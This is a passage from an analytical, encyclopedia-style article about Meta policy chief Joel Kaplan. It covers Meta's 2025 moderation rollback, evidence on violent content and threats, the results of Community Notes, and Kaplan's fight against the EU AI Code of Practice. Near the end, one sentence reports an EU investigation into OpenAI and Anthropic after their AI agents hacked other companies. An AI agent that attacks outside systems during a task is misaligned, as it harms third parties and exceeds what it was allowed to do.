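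Finally, political posts would return. Facebook had been showing people fewer of them since 2021, and Kaplan promised more to users who wanted them.

Some civil liberties groups were pleased. FIRE, which defends free speech, said the changes closely matched its own recommendations. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation made many mistakes, but hoped the lighter rules would not apply only to "hot-button U.S. political topics". Two days later it published a second post expressing concern about the new hateful conduct policy.

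*Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) called the announcement a stark sign that Meta was repositioning itself for Trump's presidency. Kaplan presented the changes on *Fox & Friends*, a program Trump was known to watch, and said Meta wanted to "work with President Trump", according to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. When a reporter asked Trump that day whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said, "Probably."

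But both men had voiced these ideas before the election. Kaplan had argued against restricting political speech since 2015, and Zuckerberg had complained in August 2024 that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid. They probably believed in most of what they announced. The election still best explains why they announced it that week, and Zuckerberg himself called the election a "cultural tipping point".

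Later that month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension. The Federal Trade Commission, now under Trump's appointees, still took Meta to trial in April 2025 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and Kaplan was at the courthouse on the first day. The administration did not drop the case, and a judge ruled for Meta that November.

### Mistakes and harmful posts

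The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its content decisions, objected to how the company had made the changes. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, published in April 2025, the Board said Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta had also published nothing about whether it had first studied the effects on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations, including a study of how reducing automated detection would affect countries at war. The Board did not oppose permissive rules in general. On the same day, a majority agreed with Meta's decision to leave up two posts that misgendered transgender people, while the whole Board told Meta to remove three posts that had supported violence during the 2024 riots in Britain.

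Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved wrongful removals in the United States since the previous quarter. It had switched off some error-prone automated systems and now required more confidence, or several reviews, before removing a post. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent.

Social Media Today pointed out that this measure is weak because a company that removes fewer posts will also make fewer mistakes. If Meta had halved its removals and judged posts just as accurately as before, it would also have halved its mistakes.

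A better measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct, which does not improve just because Meta removes less. Meta first published it for the third quarter of 2025, when it was above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram worldwide. By mid-2026 it was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. Kaplan's estimate of one or two mistakes in ten implies precision of 80 to 90 percent before the changes, so it could have improved by more than ten percentage points or hardly at all. His estimate also left out large-scale actions against spam, and Meta itself judges which removals were correct.

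Precision does not count the harmful posts that Meta misses. For those, the company publishes prevalence, its estimate of the share of all views that go to posts breaking a given rule. Meta has repeatedly said that prevalence stayed stable in most areas. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the main exception:

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
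| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewers' training and labeling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

These figures come from several reports, including Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta presented each rise as an isolated exception, but together they tripled prevalence in a year and a half. It is still low, at about one view in 500. Some of the increase may also be an artifact of the new labeling, and Meta has said that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, which makes comparisons over time even harder. But Meta itself attributed part of the rise in early 2025, and the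 further rise that spring, to its efforts to reduce mistakes, which is the tradeoff Zuckerberg had described.

Other kinds of content changed less or declined. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent by mid-2026, after Meta began using large language models to find it.

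A more basic problem with using prevalence to test the new rules is that it counts only what the current rules forbid. Once Meta allowed certain insults, they were no longer counted, so the prevalence of hate speech could stay flat while users saw more of what Meta had called hate speech in 2024.

### Threats against members of Congress

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published a study that did not depend on Meta's definitions. Its researchers used AI models to classify nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House, from the six months before the changes and the six months after. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals.

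Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* also gave the total number of comments, which rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. This changes the picture considerably. Dividing the counts by the totals gives these rates:

| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
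| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

The number of threats quadrupled, but the rate of threats per comment rose by only about two-thirds. The rate of harassment did not change. The number of threats is what matters to a member of Congress, but the rate is more useful for judging moderation, and it suggests that weaker enforcement explains only part of the increase. Much of the rest came from the larger number of comments. Meta contributed to this by recommending political posts again, but Trump's return to office would probably have made people argue more about politics anyway, and the study had no comparison group to separate these causes.

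The AI classification was about 79 percent accurate, so the counts are rough. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company's data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be true, because Meta measures views across the whole platform and CCDH looked only at replies to politicians.

The study also used Meta's enforcement data. Automated removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the changes to 17.2 million in the six months after, while reports from users rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Kaplan's plan relied on users to report lesser violations, but the increase in their reports made up for very little of the drop. These figures don't measure how many of the posts that Meta no longer removed were harmful.

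### Community Notes in practice

Meta's fact-checking program in the United States ended in April 2025, as community notes began to appear. Uptake has been slow. In September 2025 Meta said it had published only 6 percent of more than 15,000 proposed notes, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. By the end of that month the notes program had more than 90,000 contributors and just over 2,000 published notes, or about a dozen a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads nationwide.

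Meta later asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out if it expanded Community Notes abroad. The Board replied in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) that the delays and the small number of published notes raised "serious doubts" about how well notes could address harmful misinformation. It advised against introducing them in countries in crisis or with a history of organized disinformation. The Board did not evaluate the American program, and Meta had given it only high-level figures, in confidence. Meta responded in *Community Notes PAO* (2026) that notes were "not a replacement for our content moderation". That is true of posts dangerous enough for Meta to remove, but in the United States notes replaced fact-checkers for false posts below that threshold.

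Independent research has mostly examined X, which pioneered the system and publishes its data. The findings are relevant to Meta because it started from X's algorithm, though X differs in its users and volume of notes. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, found that the odds of raters judging a note helpful were 2.33 times higher if it linked to an outside source. Raters also gave lower ratings to notes that cited strongly biased sources on either side. This supports Kaplan's hope that requiring agreement would keep notes from becoming partisan.

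The same requirement makes the system slow and leaves gaps. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a simulation in which the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and small coordinated groups could influence which ones appeared. Other research has found that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts, but *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable reduction in misleading posts by users after they were corrected.

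Notes also depend on professional fact-checking, which Kaplan's announcement weakened. Volunteers can cover far more posts than the world's 439 fact-checking projects, but they often rely on professionals' existing work, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). Meta had been one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checkers. After the announcement, 30 percent of the organizations in an industry survey expected to publish less and 8 percent thought they might close, according to *Community Notes* (2025). Meta has renewed fact-checking contracts outside the United States for 2026, but with less money.

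Meta has not published a comparison of fact-checking and its replacement on its own platforms, so it remains unclear whether American users are better or worse informed than they were before the change.

### Leaving in 2027

On October 20, 2026, Allen reported that Kaplan would stay through the midterm elections and into 2027 for a transition. In a statement, Zuckerberg said that Kaplan had "worked on virtually every tough issue Meta has faced" and called him a friend.

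Meta named no successor to Kaplan, according to *Meta's policy chief Joel Kaplan will leave the company in 2027* (Dina, 2026). Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chairman and a former Trump administration official, will add external affairs to a job that already includes building the company's AI infrastructure. C.J. Mahoney, the chief legal officer and a former Trump trade official, will gain policy duties. Below them, Brian Rice, a former aide to the Democrat John Kerry, runs US government affairs, and Tucker Bounds, a former spokesman for the Republican senator John McCain, has led communications since September.

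Hoffman (2026), in *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*, linked the timing to a projected Democratic wave that could bring more scrutiny of technology companies. Newton (2026), in *Joel Kaplan leaves Meta*, wrote that Kaplan had played a leading role in pushing the company to the right. Associates described Kaplan more favorably to Allen, saying he had consistently defended Zuckerberg's free speech principles, even when they were unpopular.

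Hoffman's reading is plausible, because an executive with Kaplan's reputation would be less useful in dealing with a Democratic Congress. But Kaplan had already worked for Facebook through the Obama and Biden years, and Meta is giving his duties mainly to two people who served under Trump, which would be an odd choice if it wanted to court Democrats. He may also have just wanted to leave after more than 15 years. Neither he nor Meta has given a public reason for the timing, and by early December 2026 he had not announced a next job.

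## Public positions on AI and European regulation, 2025–2026

Kaplan's new job also made him Meta's main spokesman on AI law. His advice on content had mostly become public through leaks, but on AI he spoke publicly under his own name. He nearly always said "we" and was announcing or defending company policy, so these statements are good evidence of what Meta wanted but weaker evidence of his own beliefs.

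Kaplan's best-known statements concerned Europe. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Because the Act describes these duties briefly and broadly, independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice with detailed steps a company can take to show that it complies.

### Brussels and Munich, February 2025

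On February 4, 2025, a month after his promotion, Kaplan called the draft European AI Code of Practice "unworkable and infeasible" at a Meta event in Brussels. He said it would create "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*). Eight technology lobby groups had told the European Commission in January that the Code would add requirements not in the law. Both complaints were about an early draft, which experts revised again before July.

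Kaplan uses "open source" to mean what specialists usually call open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, the numbers learned in training, and run or adapt the models without the developer's help. Meta had released its Llama models this way since 2023. According to Meta's summary of the event, *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation*, Kaplan urged the EU to drop its "overbearing approach" so that Europe could benefit from adopting open-source AI.

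Open models pose a problem for regulators. A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, fix faults or switch the model off, but it can't do this for other people's copies once the weights are public. Rules that assume continuing control are therefore hard to meet. The final Code partly allows for this, for example by no longer requiring developers to protect a model's weights from theft once they have published them.

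Kaplan repeated the case for open-source AI on February 16 at the Munich Security Conference, where he said the United States and Europe should promote it together so that Western nations would win the AI race (Meta's *Joel Kaplan at the Munich Security Conference*). He drew more attention by saying that if a government discriminated against a company, that "should be highlighted to that company's home government", and that Meta would do so with Trump. In *Zuckerberg’s new policy chief warns EU Meta will run to Trump*, Hetzner (2025) presented this as a threat to call the president whenever Brussels punished Meta.

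In *Meta 'won't shy' from calling Trump if EU digital rules target company*, a Bloomberg report published by the Irish Examiner, Kaplan also said that Meta would always work within Europe's laws, which limits his threat to lobbying. He said the administration would have to judge whether a fine was unfair. He also said that regulation had put Europe's economy at a "tremendous disadvantage" and that Europe should not measure its success by the number and size of its fines.

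Kaplan repeated the discrimination argument that April, when the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. He said the Commission was handicapping American companies while letting Chinese and European ones follow different standards, and he called the changes it demanded a "multi-billion-dollar tariff". Five of the seven companies the law then covered were American, but the other two were ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the Dutch travel company Booking. The rules didn't apply to smaller European rivals because of their size.

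### What the Code asks and what a signature changes

The Commission published the final Code on July 10, 2025. Eight days later Kaplan wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that Meta would not sign.

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they are powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk. Training Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 took almost four times as many.

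These duties come from the Act and bind Meta whether or not it signs the Code. They have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will concentrate on checking that signatories follow the Code. A company that refuses to sign has to report its own measures and explain why they are enough, for instance in a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. The Act lets the Commission take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

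Signing is a limited legal commitment. A company can withdraw at any time or leave out a chapter, though if it leaves one out, it has to prove compliance with that chapter's duties in another way. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta could also have signed only part, but it signed none of the chapters.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan said that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers", went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". His statement, which TipRanks reposted at length, does not name any provision of the Code.

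Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is the weakest. The Commission says signatories get "more legal certainty" than companies that prove compliance by other methods (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). It has an interest in saying so, but the texts mostly support the claim. The Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training data, without specifying what meets either standard. The Code fills in much of this, though it has vague terms of its own, such as "acceptable" risk, and signing it does not guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. Still, a company that refuses to sign has to satisfy the same vague law with less guidance. On the day of Kaplan's post, the Commission also published guidelines on whom the rules cover (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

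Kaplan was on firmer ground when he said the Code exceeds the Act. The main differences are these:

| Subject | What the Act requires | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Technical records for regulators, and information for companies that build on the model | A standard form, and normally a 14-day limit for answering those companies |
| Copyright | A policy for complying with EU copyright law, including publishers' opt-outs from data mining | Keeping web crawlers off known piracy sites, measures against infringing outputs, and a channel for complaints |
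| Systemic risk | Testing the model, and assessing and reducing the risks | A written safety framework, four risks that every signatory must assess, and a report to the regulator for each model |
| Outside testing | No explicit duty; the preamble mentions internal or independent testing | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Serious incidents | A report "without undue delay" | First reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

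Most of these additions make a general duty more specific, which is the purpose of a code of practice. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* points out that the Act already obliges developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. But the Act's articles don't clearly require independent evaluators or the complaints channel, so the Code does go beyond the Act in places, though "far beyond" is an exaggeration.

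The Commission suggests that companies outside the Code compare their own measures with it, which weakens the reply that nobody has to sign. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* in December 2026 that regulators now expect companies to sign the Code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Code works as an informal standard even for Meta, which makes it more important that parts of it lack a clear basis in the law.

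Kaplan's prediction that AI would slow in Europe is the hardest to test. European rules had delayed some of Meta's products before. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but that dispute was mainly about data protection. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, shared Kaplan's concern that the Code could slow AI in Europe, though Google signed it.

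But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed and continued to develop advanced models. The best-known delays of 2026 had other causes. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, OpenAI and Anthropic first gave certain models only to selected users because the models were so good at hacking. These examples are evidence against a large slowdown, but they can't rule out a small one, or one that mostly affects companies with fewer lawyers.

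To show that European business agreed with him, Kaplan cited a letter in which 44 large companies, including Airbus, Siemens and SAP, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act. They wrote before the final Code came out, so the letter does not show that they opposed it. Mistral, a French AI developer that publishes the weights of many of its models, supported both a two-year delay and the Code. Its support makes it hard to argue that no open-weight developer could accept the Code. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that the Commission had declined the delay, and that OpenAI considered the Code a workable way to meet the rules.

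The businesses later got part of what they wanted. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The rules on general-purpose models took effect on time.

### Meta and the AI Act in late 2026

By October 2026 Meta still had not signed, and its position on open models had changed. That month it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for coding and agentic tasks, but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing both safety and capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

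Kaplan's February 2025 argument that the EU is burdening open source is weaker now that Meta's most powerful models are mostly closed. Those models are the most likely to face the AI Act's full rules, and Meta can't describe rules on closed models as a burden on open source. The Act already exempts free and open models from most documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Llama might not have qualified for this exemption anyway, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licenses with restrictions based on the number of users, and Llama's license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

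The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $5 billion. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

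The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security and outside testing, and more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately answer when reporters asked whether it was one of them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

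In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Both companies had signed the Code, so signing does not protect a company from investigation after a serious incident. The Commission has not publicly named Meta in any inquiry under the AI Act, and it is too early to say whether refusing to sign has harmed the company.

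### China, investment and state laws

Kaplan made his argument more fully in *Inside the AI race*, a conversation that Meta paid the news site Axios to publish, apparently in autumn 2025. Axios's publisher asked the questions and did not challenge the answers. The piece is advertising, but it is useful as a statement of Meta's case.

Kaplan said that building "personal super intelligence" would take computing power, energy, talent and data, and that governments should make all four easier to get. Personal superintelligence is Zuckerberg's term for AI that surpasses human abilities and that each person can direct toward their own goals. Kaplan said China would invest a trillion dollars by 2030 and its government would remove any obstacles its companies faced. He said the United States was ahead, "but we're not leading by much", and cited as evidence DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released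 a highly competitive open-weight model at the start of the year.

DeepSeek did show that the American lead was small. Kaplan gave no source for the trillion dollars, and his argument doesn't show which rules would cause the United States to lose its lead. A shortage of electricity for data centers could plausibly do so, but a form for documenting a model is much less likely to. The AI Act also applies to Chinese models offered in the EU, so as written it does not favor them there.

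The policies Kaplan wanted also have drawbacks. Meta is building a $50 billion data center in Louisiana, the kind of investment he says governments should encourage. Platformer, citing the New York Times, wrote that the project involved dozens of nondisclosure agreements and up to $10 billion in sales-tax breaks, and that officials held no public meeting before announcing it.

Kaplan said that state legislators had introduced about 1,100 AI bills in 2025 and that companies would struggle to comply with such a "patchwork". He wanted AI regulated at the federal level and praised the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for removing obstacles to investment. Preferring one national law to 50 state laws is reasonable, but Congress had not passed a general AI law, so blocking the state bills would have left companies with few binding rules. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a proposed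 moratorium on state AI regulation. The EU had adopted a single law for 27 countries, and Kaplan opposed much of that too. His positions are more consistent with a preference for lighter regulation than with a preference for uniform regulation.

Meta has also created four political action committees to fight state AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer, which cited the New York Times for the figure. (Platformer's columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor.) Platformer attributes the spending to the company and does not mention Kaplan. As head of policy, he may well have helped plan it, but there is no public evidence of his role.

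### Catastrophic risk

Kaplan has said very little in public about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In the Axios conversation, he acknowledged "massive risks like chemical, nuclear or biological advances". He said that Meta was building in safety from the beginning and had published a safety framework to show policymakers that it was aware of the dangers. He then returned to competition with China, saying "you can't lose the forest for the trees".

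In the framework, published the day before Kaplan's Brussels speech, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable certain catastrophic cyberattacks or chemical or biological attacks and the company could not reduce the risk enough. This resembles part of the Code's safety chapter. But the 2025 version of the framework left out loss of control and harmful manipulation, and Meta decided whether a model had reached the threshold for stopping. Under the Code, Meta would have had to report to a regulator and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. Kaplan has not publicly explained whether he objected to those requirements.

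Kaplan has not said publicly whether he thinks people could lose control of advanced AI. In his 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg called a balance of power "the foundation of safety", and Platformer criticized him for treating even a one-month delay to American releases as a danger. But Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who asked the US government in July 2026 to develop a framework for slowing AI development.
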